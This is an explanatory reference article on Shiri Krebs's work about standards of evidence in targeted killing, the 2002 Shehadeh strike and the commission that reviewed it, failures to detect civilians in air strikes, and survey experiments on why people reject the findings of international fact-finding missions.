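# Shiri Krebs on uncertainty, intelligence and fact-finding in targeting decisions

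## The reasonable commander and the evidence needed before a strike

Shiri Krebs is a law professor at Deakin University who studies how soldiers, intelligence agencies and investigators decide what the facts are when they cannot be sure. Much of her early work concerns targeted killing (a state's planned use of lethal force against a person identified in advance) and how much the state should have to know about that person before it strikes.

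The rules come from international humanitarian law, or the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the relevant ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. But *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), a US Army lawyer's account of Israeli practice published by Articles of War, reports that both regard most of its targeting rules as customary law. Customary law binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty. This section assumes that the law of war applies, though it is disputed whether a given strike falls under it or under the much stricter rules for police.

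### What a commander has to find out

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at military targets and never at protected civilians, so the commander has to know who or what is at the aim point. In a war between armies, a uniform usually shows who is a combatant. Against a group that wears none, the commander has to work out whether the person belongs to the group and, if not, whether he has lost a civilian's protection by directly participating in hostilities. Under article 51(3), that loss lasts only "for such time" as he participates, so it matters both what he is doing and whether he is doing it now. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb.

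Lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation in hostilities, and the definition affects what evidence a commander needs. Krebs compares two definitions in *‘Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell’*, a 2015 policy paper for the Israel Democracy Institute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2009 guidance, looks at whether the person's act meets three conditions: it must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people and things; it must do so directly, in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete operation; and its purpose must be to support one side in the conflict. The Israeli High Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, looked at the person's function, and therefore included people who gather intelligence on the army or drive fighters to and from the fighting. Krebs prefers the ICRC's conditions because they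 tie the loss of protection to a particular attack.

Proportionality bars an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander has to forecast how many civilians will be in range, what the weapon will do to them, and what the target's death will achieve. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, and some of the delegates who drafted the Protocol complained about this.

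The law also requires precautions in attack. Under article 57, planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. So a commander also has to consider what else there is time to find out, and at what risk.

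### How much doubt is too much

Under article 50(1) of the Protocol, an attacker who is still in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

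On a literal reading, any doubt would stop an attack. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading as contrary to long state practice, but the drafting record gives little indication of how much doubt should prevent an attack. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed keeping the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Australia proposed keeping it until the person's status was otherwise established. The delegates rejected both amendments and left the level of doubt unspecified. Governments, judges and expert groups have since supplied their own wording.

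| Authority | Wording | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| UK military manual, 2004 | only "substantial doubt" earns a person the benefit of the doubt | civilian status |
| Israeli High Court, concurring opinion, 2006 | information must be "well based, strong, and convincing" | direct participation |
| ICRC guidance, 2009 | the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances | direct participation |
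| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, 2009 | doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back | civilian status |
| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, 2009 | "more likely than not" | which civilian harm counts as expected |
| US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq | "reasonable certainty" | identifying a military target |
| US policy of 2013 for strikes away from active battlefields | "near certainty" | the target, and the absence of harm to non-combatants |

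None of the authorities in Schmitt and Schauss's 2019 survey sets a percentage. The closest is "more likely than not", which implies anything above 50%, but that phrase concerns the civilian harm a commander must count, not whether the target is the right person. The two American phrases come from rules of engagement and from policy, which a government can tighten or relax without changing the law. The 2016 edition of the US military's law of war manual denied that the presumptions in articles 50 and 52 are customary law, though it too ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Israel, by contrast, accepts both presumptions.

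Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time, rather than by a number. The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Protocol. Schmitt and Schauss support the comparison with a reasonable attacker by citing the 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and they apply it to proportionality. The limit to information available at the time has firmer support in the treaty text, because article 52(2) defines military objectives by "the circumstances ruling at the time". Under the UK manual, commanders decide on their assessment of the information they have at the relevant time. Articles of War reports that the Israeli military applies a standard of "reasonableness" on the same basis.

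The reasonable commander standard protects commanders from hindsight. An officer who acts on good information has not necessarily broken the law by killing the wrong person, but an officer who strikes on a guess may have broken it even if the target was the right one. This seems a sensible way to judge people who must decide under fire. But the standard settles only whose judgement counts and on what information. It does not establish how sure the commander must be or how much evidence a reasonable decision requires. Article 57 only partly fills that gap, because it requires only what is "feasible".

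### Krebs's threshold

Krebs proposes a standard of proof for targeted killing. Her policy paper centers on the 2002 Israeli strike on the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh, but its argument is general and rests on four premises.

Killing is irreversible, whereas a state can release a prisoner it detained by mistake. But all killing in war is irreversible, including the killing of a soldier in a trench, so irreversibility alone cannot support the argument.

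States build their target lists from classified intelligence, which the person on the list never sees and which, Krebs writes, can "rarely—if ever—be challenged". As a result, no opponent with a motive to find flaws in the case helps correct errors before the strike, and usually none does afterwards.

The target may be innocent. Suspected terrorists are, in Krebs's words, "just that: suspects". They wear no uniform, membership of their organisations is often vague, and someone an agency has wrongly listed has no obvious way to get off the list.

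The last premise is that the evidence should concern a future attack, because governments defend targeted killing as prevention. Krebs objects that some states have justified strikes with evidence of past crimes. She also points to a 2010 memorandum in which the US Justice Department found that Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen, posed a "continued and imminent" threat, about 14 months before the strike that killed him. She finds it unclear how anyone could establish imminence that far ahead.

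Krebs concludes from these premises that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence that the target is currently involved in a concrete attack. In American civil law, that standard is higher than the balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. She does not require evidence that a court would admit, proof of what the suspect is thinking, or visual proof of imminent danger. Once the state has shown that the target is involved, it may strike at any time while the plot is under way.

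This argument makes two demands. The first is about how sure the state must be, and the premises about irreversibility, secrecy and innocence support it well. The second is about what the state must be sure of, namely present involvement in a particular plot, and only the premise about prevention supports it. A reader could accept the "clear and convincing" standard and still think that proof of a continuing military role in the group should be enough. Much of the later dispute is about the second demand, although both sides frame it as a dispute about proof.

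### Cohen and Mimran's objections

Amichai Cohen, a professor of international law, and Tal Mimran, then a doctoral student, answered Krebs in the same volume. They agree with much of the paper, including independent outside review of strikes. They also accept that a state needs "concrete evidence" that a person is constantly and continuously involved in terrorist activity. Once the state has that evidence, they argue, the person has given up a civilian's protection, and the state does not need to show that he is planning a specific operation on the day of the strike.

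They object on practical grounds that states could almost never meet Krebs's threshold. Intelligence services cannot tell whether a man is planning an attack or studying a religious text, and people plan their work over dinner or on the way to the garage. If a state had to wait for visible proof of imminent danger, it could shoot only where police could already shoot in self-defence, and the law of armed conflict would add nothing. They also worry that states might turn to ground raids, which may kill more civilians, and that excessive limits might push the practice back into secrecy.

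The more interesting objection is that a high standard of proof would lead commanders to strike replaceable attackers and spare senior planners, who are the most dangerous. Surveillance can watch people carry out attacks, but the planners who give the orders stay out of sight, so evidence against them is harder to get.

Cohen and Mimran hold that existing law requires only the prior knowledge "expected of a reasonable commander". These critics introduce the reasonable commander into the exchange, and Krebs states no theory of that standard in the policy paper or in the reply. Although she does not put it this way, one could recast her threshold as a claim about what a reasonable commander would insist on before a planned killing.

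Krebs replies that the critics have reversed the burden of proof. They treat terrorism as a lasting identity, established by an unspecified amount of evidence, so that a person is a "terrorist until proven otherwise". She also finds their position paradoxical, because they would deny the law's protection to those who misuse it but resist having to show by concrete evidence that a given person does. She asks how a state that cannot show someone is plotting now can know that he is an "active" terrorist. If nobody can meet the threshold, Krebs writes, that is probably the best argument against targeted killing, because the practice rests on the claim that states can identify and stop attacks in advance.

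That last point is strong against a government that defends a strike as prevention, but weaker against one that treats the target as equivalent to an enemy soldier, whom the law lets an army attack even while asleep. Cohen and Mimran have roughly the second position in mind. The charge that they reverse the burden of proof is also somewhat overstated, since they do require concrete evidence, though Krebs is plainly right that they never say how much. They also attack demands for mind-reading and visual proof that the printed policy paper expressly disclaims. The reply gives no direct answer on senior planners. Krebs's definition does cover them, since planning and organising a concrete attack count as involvement, but that involvement is still difficult to prove.

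### Sliding scales

Three years before this exchange, Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, had tried to define more precisely how certain the reasonable commander must be by borrowing from American police law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts have interpreted "reasonable" to require more information for more intrusive actions. An officer needs only reasonable suspicion to pat someone down for weapons, but needs probable cause to arrest them.

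Corn proposes a similar scale of evidence for commanders. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, commanders would need something like reasonable suspicion to strike enemy soldiers and their equipment, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. For unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities, they would need the equivalent of clear and convincing proof.

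Corn, a former US Army lawyer, warns in the same article against letting the human-rights rules of law enforcement into targeting. Yet for the strikes closest to Krebs's concern, he uses the phrase she would use in 2015. They agree only on how sure the state must be. Corn's commander must be sure that the target is a lawful military objective, while Krebs's must be sure that the target is involved in a current plot.

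Schmitt and Schauss think fixed tiers misdescribe how armies decide. They propose a balance and write it as a formula. An attacker may treat the target as a military objective when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

The probability on the left combines the chance that the target is correctly identified, the chance that the weapon kills, and how closely the death is linked to the effect the attacker wants. The probability on the right is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills.

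For a strike on one person, the weapon is about equally likely to kill him whoever he is, so that term drops out. If the right person's death is also certain to bring the desired effect, the condition reduces to *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *A*), where *p* is the chance of having the right person, *A* is the value of the effect and *H* is the value of the harm done by killing the wrong person. The simplification and the numbers that follow are this reference's own. If the effect and the harm weigh the same, *p* must exceed 50%. If the effect weighs three times as much as the harm, *p* must exceed 25%, and if it weighs a third as much, *p* must exceed 75%.

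Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should calculate with the formula, and they exclude attacks based on mere speculation, whatever the target's value. But in their approach, the more valuable the target, the less certain the attacker has to be, and they accept that a blow to enemy command may justify an attack despite a "significant likelihood of misidentification". This solves the problem about senior planners by moving the risk onto anyone who resembles one. A man an agency mistakes for a commander gets less protection than one it mistakes for a foot soldier, though neither has done anything. Krebs's threshold does not change with the target's value, which is probably the deepest difference between the two approaches.

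In the proportionality assessment, they also count each civilian at risk, discounted by the likelihood of harm. Suppose ten people live in a house that an attack would destroy, and there is a 30% chance that they are at home. The commander would then weigh the equivalent of three deaths. Under the Harvard manual's "more likely than not" standard, the commander would weigh none. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law for cyber operations, would count all ten or none, depending on whether the harm is "expected" or merely speculative. All three approaches are defensible readings of the same sentence in the treaty.

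The law judges each strike alone, on the information available at the time, but it also helps to look at many strikes together. In an example of this reference's own, an agency's confidence is well calibrated, so when it reports 75% it is right three times in four. In 100 strikes at that level, about 25 would hit the wrong person, and at 90% about 10 would, not counting harm to bystanders. Judged alone, every one of those mistaken decisions might pass the reasonable commander test. Corn quotes the maxim from search law that "reasonable does not always mean right".

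It is generous to assume that agencies are well calibrated. If an agency that reports 90% confidence is right only three times in four, the number of wrong people rises back to 25, and outsiders are unlikely to notice while the files stay secret. *Rethinking Targeted Killing Policy* (Krebs, 2017) opens with a US airstrike near Raqqa in August 2015 that was meant for Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for Islamic State, but killed three civilians and injured five. A second strike killed Hussain 11 days later. US Central Command acknowledged the error the following January, in an announcement that covered the first strike in 32 words and did not say how strong or recent the evidence had been.

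## Missing information and the duty to look for civilians

A commander can identify the target correctly and still know very little about the people nearby. In the case Krebs examines most closely, the bomb hit the intended house and killed the intended man, and the dispute is about the other people it killed.

### The strike on Salah Shehadeh

Shehadeh led the military wing of Hamas in Gaza. On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza City where he was hiding. The bomb killed Shehadeh, his assistant, his wife, his daughter Iman and 11 other people in and around the neighbouring buildings, and injured about 150. Iman Matar, aged 27, died with five children in one of the tin shacks beside the house. Muna al-Huti, aged 22, died with her two children in a building the planners called the garage house.

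Krebs's two accounts agree on the total of 15 dead but not on every detail. Her 2015 policy paper gives the daughter's age as 15 and says nine children died. Her 2017 article gives the daughter's age as 15 in one place and 14 in another. It also counts nine children but names only eight, including Iman.

Israel had tracked Shehadeh through seven hideouts and abandoned several earlier plans, twice because it knew his daughter was present. Krebs reconstructs the final decision from the 112-page report of a commission the government later appointed. On 19 July the deputy head of the Israel Security Agency (ISA), which initiates such operations, met ISA and Air Force staff. The Air Force officers warned that even a perfect hit would damage the tin shacks and the garage house most. They believed the garage house would be empty at night but expected at least several dead and wounded in the shacks.

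The deputy head decided to hold off and look for a ground operation that would better protect bystanders. The ISA's southern regional chief appealed at once to the head of the agency, who reversed the decision. The head reasoned that attacks on Israelis were growing more frequent and severe, that a practical alternative was unlikely, and that they might lose the chance to kill Shehadeh if they discussed one. Later that day the army's head of operations recommended waiting until the shacks were empty. At the final meeting he and the deputy chief of staff asked for more time to gather information, but the chief of staff approved the plan. He assumed that the garage house would be empty, and he judged that the risk of killing a few bystanders was proportionate to the attacks that Shehadeh's death would prevent.

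Over the next three days the strike was postponed several times because there was conclusive evidence that Shehadeh's daughter and other children were nearby. The defence minister, who was abroad, approved the operation after his military secretary briefed him by phone. The briefing did not cover the alternatives, the danger to the shacks or the disagreement among senior officials.

### What the commission decided

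The military's chief lawyer declined to open a criminal investigation, and human rights groups petitioned the Supreme Court. The state then agreed to set up a commission. Its three original members were a former chief military lawyer, a retired general and a former head of operations at the ISA. When the chairman died, a retired Supreme Court judge replaced him. The commission reported in February 2011, more than eight years after the strike.

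The commission found that Shehadeh and his assistant were lawful targets and that the expected death of Shehadeh's wife was proportionate. It found the deaths of his daughter and the 11 others excessive, but accepted that officials had not anticipated this outcome and would have cancelled the strike if they had. It judged the operation lawful on the information available at the time and held nobody responsible.

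The commission was more critical of the intelligence. The agencies had put their resources into finding Shehadeh rather than studying his surroundings, partly because they feared that asking about the neighbours would alert him. At one stage, someone had presented a lack of information about people near the house as information that nobody was there. The commission recommended more intelligence work on civilians, written guidelines, and full records of future decisions.

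Krebs credits the report with unusual openness but argues that its authors believed whatever the security agencies told them. They accepted, for example, that striking at night reduced the risk to civilians, even though people living in shacks would be asleep inside them. They also attributed nearby damage to the bomb's shock wave rather than its impact, although a shock wave is a foreseeable effect of a one-ton bomb.

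Her main legal complaint is that the commission did not separate individual criminal responsibility from state responsibility. Even if no individual committed a crime, Israel could still have broken the rules on proportionality or precautions in attack, and the commission never examined that possibility. This seems right, since an outcome can be unexpected either because nobody could have known or because nobody made a reasonable effort to find out. The deaths in this case were also not entirely unexpected. The chief of staff had accepted that a few bystanders might die, and was surprised mostly by the number.

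### When silence counts as evidence

The commission's reasoning depends on what it called positive information, meaning affirmative evidence that civilians are present. The commission held that without such information, officials could assume the daughter was not in the house, even though the deputy head of the ISA had objected to the plan because he feared she was. It treated the shacks the same way. Aerial photographs showed water tanks and satellite dishes on their roofs, everyone knew the area was crowded, and the Air Force had forecast casualties there, but the commission called this evidence "speculative" and "unclear".

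Krebs objects that such a rule encourages states "to shoot with their eyes closed". If only positive information counts and agencies need not look for it, they can permit a strike simply by not asking who lives nearby. Her policy paper takes its title, *‘Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell’*, from this problem.

The rule lumps together three states of knowledge:

- **Evidence of absence.** Someone watched the shacks closely enough to notice residents and saw none.
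- **No evidence.** Nobody watched.
- **Inconclusive evidence of presence.** Something, such as a satellite dish, suggests residents without proving that anyone is at home.

Under the commission's rule, planners may proceed in all three cases as though the shacks were empty.

An example of this reference's own shows how far apart these are. Suppose there is a 70% chance, before anyone looks, that people are in the shacks. If nobody looks, the silence carries no information and the chance is still 70%. Now suppose that a search would detect people 80% of the time when they are there, and would never report people in an empty shack. If that search finds nobody, the chance that the shacks are occupied falls to about 32%:

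*(0.70 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30) ≈ 0.32*

Here 0.70 × 0.20 is the chance that people are there and the search misses them, and 0.30 is the chance that the shacks are empty. A second, independent search that also found nobody would lower the probability that people are there to about 9%. If a search would detect people only 10% of the time, finding nobody lowers the probability only from 70% to 68%. Inconclusive signs of occupation can raise it. If satellite dishes are three times as common on occupied shacks as on empty ones, seeing them raises the probability from 70% to about 88%.

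Krebs worries that the commission's rule gives an agency that is keen to strike an incentive not to search. With the same numbers, the better search would find people 56% of the time (70% × 80%), and the strike would have to wait each time, while an agency that didn't search would never have to wait.

Krebs also charges that officials had positive information about civilians nearby and ignored it. She moves rather quickly between this charge and her first. This one fits the shacks better, because officials had the photographs and the casualty forecast and argued about them at length, whereas her first charge fits the garage house, which they assumed would be empty.

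Krebs prefers the approach of the officials who wanted to wait and who, as she describes it, treated uncertainty as evidence that civilians would be harmed unless someone conclusively proved otherwise. Taken literally, this standard is too demanding. In the example, a 9% chance that civilians are present remains even after two searches find none, and hardly any strike in a crowded city could meet the standard. Schmitt and Schauss propose a less demanding alternative, which is to include the probability in the proportionality assessment, so that a 32% chance that a family is at home counts as 32% rather than as zero.

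The Protocol's presumption of civilian status covers doubt about who a person is, not doubt about whether anyone is there, so a duty to look has to come from article 57, on precautions. Lubin (2022), in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, finds that article vague but cites several authorities that make it more specific. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets. The Red Cross has said that even slight doubt obliges a commander to ask for more information.

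Those statements are mainly about checking the target itself. On bystanders, the Israeli government accepted in a 2015 report that militaries must make "reasonable efforts to collect information" about the collateral damage they expect. That seems hard to reconcile with treating a lack of information about civilians as evidence that there were none. The duty extends only to what is feasible, and the commission reasonably argued that questions about the neighbours might have warned Shehadeh. But planners could have taken account of the photographs they already had without questioning anyone.

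### How intelligence goes wrong

Krebs attributes such errors mostly to psychology and organisation, and most of the research she uses comes from other settings. On overconfidence, she cites 1980 work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that experts think they can estimate failure rates far more precisely than they can. She also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on how analysts who mistakenly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Her evidence for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept information that fits existing beliefs, comes from general social psychology.

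Krebs relies on Irving Janis's study of policy fiascos and an article about Enron's board to discuss groupthink, in which a close-knit group values agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. Ephraim Kahana's review of Israeli intelligence failures, which found that agencies tend to overestimate threats, is closer to her subject. Her only testimony from someone involved in targeted killing comes from Harold Koh, a senior US government lawyer, who told a friend that trying to stop a strike was like trying to halt a freight train.

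This research makes error plausible, but it does not measure how often targeting agencies err. Groupthink is also a poor fit for the Shehadeh case, because senior officials objected at every meeting. Their superiors overruled them, and the minister never heard of their objections. Jervis's observation about lost uncertainty fits much better, because an assumption that the garage house was empty went up the chain of command and became a basis for the final approval.

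Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, wrote that analysts often fail to lower their confidence when relevant evidence is missing. A directive on analytic standards now requires US intelligence analysts to explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Under those standards, an analyst would have had to state and explain the assumption that the garage house was empty.

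Krebs's only figure on the causes of civilian deaths comes from the law professor Gregory McNeal. Military officials told McNeal in interviews that mistaken identification caused 70% of unintended civilian casualties in targeted killing operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. If that is right, the main problem is identifying the target, which supports Krebs's demand for clear and convincing evidence more than it supports her argument about bystanders.

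Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They compared these with Khan's reporting for the *New York Times* from the strike sites.

| Cause of civilian harm | Cases the military found credible | Sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents |
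| Failure to detect civilians | about 20% of cases | 37% of credible cases, and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |

These figures do not refute McNeal's, because his covers casualties in targeted killings, while most of these cover incidents across a whole air campaign. The two sources may also use different definitions of mistaken identification. But McNeal's figure is based on officials' recollections, while the later evidence comes from case files and site visits. The later evidence suggests that failing to notice bystanders, as in Gaza City, is at least as serious a problem as striking the wrong person.

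The files also show that some searches were unlikely to find civilians. In November 2016, a strike aimed at two fighters destroyed a house and killed eight members of a family hiding inside. Hathaway and Khan think the military probably relied on a scan of the area for civilians. But the coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home, where a scan was less likely to detect them. Such a scan is close to the search with a 10% chance of success.

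A similar confusion affected the investigations afterwards. The military labelled an allegation "noncredible" when its investigators could not determine that civilian casualties were more likely than not. The label covers both false allegations and true ones that investigators could not confirm. About 1,100 allegations received it, while the military found just over 200 credible. The military at first applied the label to a 2015 strike in Mosul that killed 18 civilians, and changed its assessment only after Khan's reporting.

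### Who should check

In the 2017 article, Krebs proposes remedies that begin before the strike, with a duty to err on the side of caution. Planners would have to investigate further when information is doubtful, and would supplement checklists and software with common sense. Political leaders would bear final responsibility and would have to question the agencies rather than defer to them. Governments would publish their criteria for choosing targets, the evidence they require and their approval process.

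After a strike, a permanent and independent committee would review the decision and the policies behind it. Its members would include people from the public defender's office or civil society as well as former officers and security experts. It could find violations of the law, recommend criminal investigations and decide whether the state should pay reparations.

Cohen and Mimran, who also favour independent review, accept that the commission could have reached other conclusions. In their view, proportionality depends on whether the attacker followed a proper procedure to establish the likely harm. They conclude that the commission understood the principle but failed to apply it to a bomb dropped on the basis of inadequate intelligence. Krebs had complained that the commission made proportionality meaningless by never explaining how it weighed the deaths. Cohen and Mimran answer that the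 principle is just as unclear in every other kind of warfare.

That is a fair answer about proportionality, but it does not justify the commission's requirement of positive information. The commission gave that requirement as a reason for its conclusion, so the rule was flawed as well as its application. More careful reviewers who accepted the same rule would probably have reached the same result.

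Cohen and Mimran also warn that permanent oversight bodies tend to adopt the point of view of the institutions they review. They give no evidence for this, though the worry is reasonable. But Krebs criticizes the Shehadeh commission, a temporary body, for seeing the case as the agencies did, so who sits on a committee may well matter more than how long it lasts.

Hathaway and Khan point out that some international courts have treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, so calling a strike a mistake does not automatically excuse the people behind it. Khan, as a journalist, did not contribute to the article's proposals for reform. In them, Hathaway argues that prosecutions will not repair a faulty system, and would instead emphasise the state's legal obligation to correct systems that keep producing avoidable errors. This proposal addresses the question that Krebs says the commission skipped,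 whether the state broke the law even if no official committed a crime.

Lubin would extend the duty to intelligence analysts. Article 57 binds those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but analysts may have produced the intelligence months earlier, sometimes in a civilian agency. The reasonable commander therefore depends on people whose work the law barely regulates. Lubin proposes a "reasonable intelligence agency" standard, which would require a state to pay compensation when careless intelligence work harmed civilians. Reviewers would ask whether analysts had corroborated their sources and let colleagues challenge their conclusions, and whether the agency had kept records and disclosed what it could. They would expect more of a planned strike than of a response to sudden fire. No treaty contains such a standard, and it would require secretive agencies to open their files. Lubin answers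 that reviewers could draw adverse conclusions from a refusal, as an international claims commission did against Eritrea in 2004.

Lubin's opening case closely resembles the Shehadeh case. In November 2019 Israel struck a site at Deir al-Balah in Gaza, killing a family of eight. Its military had listed the site as a training complex of the armed group Islamic Jihad. Herders had been living in shacks there for some time, and according to the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, nobody had checked the area for civilians at any stage. The military said it had not expected any civilian harm. The strike came eight years after the Shehadeh commission said it was satisfied that the process had improved, but one strike cannot show how Israeli practice changed overall.

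## International fact-finding and why people reject its findings

The Shehadeh commission was a national inquiry, and a state's critics rarely trust its investigations of itself. They often call for an international fact-finding mission instead. Such a mission is usually a small team appointed by a UN body. It interviews witnesses, visits the sites if the authorities let it in, and publishes a report. It cannot compel anyone to testify, and its recommendations are not binding, so it depends on persuasion.

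Krebs's dissertation, *Just facts* (2017), treats fact-finding missions and targeted killing as parts of one problem. Agencies may get the facts wrong before a strike, and the public may refuse to believe the facts afterwards.

### Legal findings without a court

In *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding*, Krebs (2017) counted 66 UN missions between 1945 and 2015, 38 of them in the last decade of that period. The UN set up 95% of them to investigate alleged violations of international law. Only 17 mandates mentioned fact-finding, and one mentioned the truth. The UN instructed nine of the 28 earlier missions to promote accountability, compared with 24 of the 38 later ones.

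Fact-finding missions resemble the "naming and shaming" campaigns of human rights groups, which publicise violations so that outside condemnation will push a society to stop them. Krebs says this strategy assumes that a report will settle what happened, and that publicity will then lead the accused society to punish the offenders. Missions also produce legal analyses partly out of habit. In 2013 the UN Human Rights Council asked for a report on "the human rights situation" in the Central African Republic. The mission delivered a legal analysis that found both sides responsible for gross violations, and neither the resolution nor the report explained why it took that form.

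Fact-finding missions use the terms of criminal law but apply a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires for conviction. Many use "reasonable grounds to believe", the International Criminal Court's test for an arrest warrant. The court requires "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A mission may therefore report a war crime on evidence that would justify an arrest but not a conviction, and most people who hear about the report will probably take it as a verdict of guilt. Krebs (2020), in *Law Wars*, adds that missions often lack the accused state's cooperation and so cannot properly support conclusions about individual criminal responsibility.

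### The 2009 report on Gaza

Israel's Operation Cast Lead in Gaza lasted from 27 December 2008 to 18 January 2009. Before it ended, the Human Rights Council condemned Israel's "massive violations" and created a mission to investigate violations by Israel. Richard Goldstone, the South African judge later appointed to lead the mission, insisted that its mandate cover all violations in the conflict.

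The report came out that September. It called the operation "a deliberately disproportionate attack designed to punish, humiliate and terrorize a civilian population", and accused Palestinian armed groups of war crimes for firing rockets at Israeli civilians. It acknowledged that its findings did not meet the standard of proof for a criminal trial. Israel's defence minister called the report false and distorted, and in a poll soon afterwards 93.5% of Jewish Israelis said it was biased against Israel.

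It is hard to tell from this case why people rejected the report. NGO Monitor's *The Goldstone Report on Gaza*, a hostile factsheet, objects to the Council's mandate, the mission's methods and its work with campaign groups NGO Monitor considers political. A Hoover Institution commentary describes disputes over the facts and the law. In 2011 Goldstone wrote that later investigations indicated Israel had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy, though the mission's other three members stood by the report. Someone could therefore have doubted the report's conclusion about intent without being in denial.

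### How a verdict could discredit a fact

Krebs uses the term "legalization of truth" to mean establishing and interpreting facts in legal language outside courts. She argues that a legal finding against soldiers assigns guilt, which threatens people who identify with the soldiers' nation, and that they discount the information to protect that identity. She also argues that many reject the facts as well as the legal conclusion, although they could in principle accept that the soldiers killed civilians and dispute only whether it was a crime.

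Krebs expects people to judge a verdict by their existing politics, so a finding of guilt would divide them. But she expects the phrase "war crimes" to make people defensive whatever their politics, because it is itself emotionally charged.

### The American experiments

Krebs tested these claims in two surveys by the polling company YouGov, with samples matched to the US adult population. Both described the same incident as if quoting a real inquiry. In it, a militant in Afghanistan kills a US Marine with a bomb, and three Marines chase him into a marketplace, firing repeatedly. They kill him and four unarmed bystanders.

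In April 2014, 2,000 people each read a report finding that the United States had not violated international law, had violated it, or had committed war crimes. The report was attributed to the UN, a US military court or a US federal court. Respondents rated its accuracy, objectivity and fairness, and Krebs converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. She analyzed only the fairness ratings because the three ratings were highly correlated.

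On average, whether the report blamed or cleared the Marines made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was. But liberals thought reports that blamed the Marines were fairer, conservatives favored reports that cleared them, and moderates had no preference. When the UN blamed the Marines, liberals rated the report about 26 points higher than conservatives did (an effect size of 1.06, or slightly more than one standard deviation). When a military court blamed them, the gap was about 18 points (an effect size of 0.66).

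The phrase "war crimes" had a much smaller effect, lowering perceived fairness by about 5% compared with "violation" (effect size 0.15). The drop was clear among conservatives, borderline among moderates and not significant among liberals. Krebs also expected people to accept an unwelcome verdict more readily from an institution they trusted, but found no significant effect. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people judge verdicts by their politics, but only weak evidence that a harsh label makes everyone defensive.

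The other survey, of 1,000 people in December 2013, measured support for accountability. One group read only the facts. Each of the other groups also read that the Marines had, or had not, violated either international law or "universal moral standards". All respondents then said whether the Marines had done their best, whether they should be prosecuted and whether the US government should compensate the victims.

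| Attitude, on a 100-point scale | Legal blame compared with legal clearance | Moral blame compared with legal blame |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning the Marines | no significant difference | 7 points higher |
| Prosecuting them | no significant difference | 9 points higher |
| Compensating the victims | lower | 9 points higher |

A finding that the Marines had broken the law did not increase support for prosecuting them, and people were more willing to compensate the victims when the report cleared the Marines. Among those who read a report blaming the Marines, 56% thought it was fair, but only 26% both thought it was fair and supported prosecution.

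Krebs suggests that legal language alienates people, while moral language includes them. The advantage of moral language was modest (an effect size of 0.29 for prosecution). It also complicates her theory, because the moral version, too, gave a yes-or-no verdict and blamed the Marines just as plainly. If blame alone made people reject findings, it is not obvious why the moral version did better.

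These experiments provide little direct evidence about her central claim that people reject the facts, because a person can call a report unfair and still believe that four bystanders died. Every version of the 2014 survey also included a verdict, so it could not show whether omitting one would help.

### The Israeli experiment

A third experiment, reported in *Law Wars*, filled most of those gaps. In January 2017, 1,983 Jewish Israelis read a similar story set in the West Bank, in which Israeli soldiers chase a Hamas fighter into a market and kill either four or 14 unarmed Palestinians as well. The report came from either the UN Secretary-General's office or the Israeli Ministry of Defence. Krebs asked separately whether respondents believed the facts and whether they thought the report was fair.

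| Investigators' conclusion | Average belief in the facts (0–100) | Share who believed the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 58.8 | 65% |
| No conclusion | 47.2 | 49% |
| Violation | 42.3 | 44% |
| War crimes | 37.2 | 36% |

This is the best evidence for Krebs's claim, because changing only the verdict changed how many people believed the account. Perceived fairness followed the same pattern. The number of deaths made no difference to belief. Anger at the report was 22 points higher with a war crimes finding than with no conclusion. Guilt and empathy stayed low with or without a condemnation.

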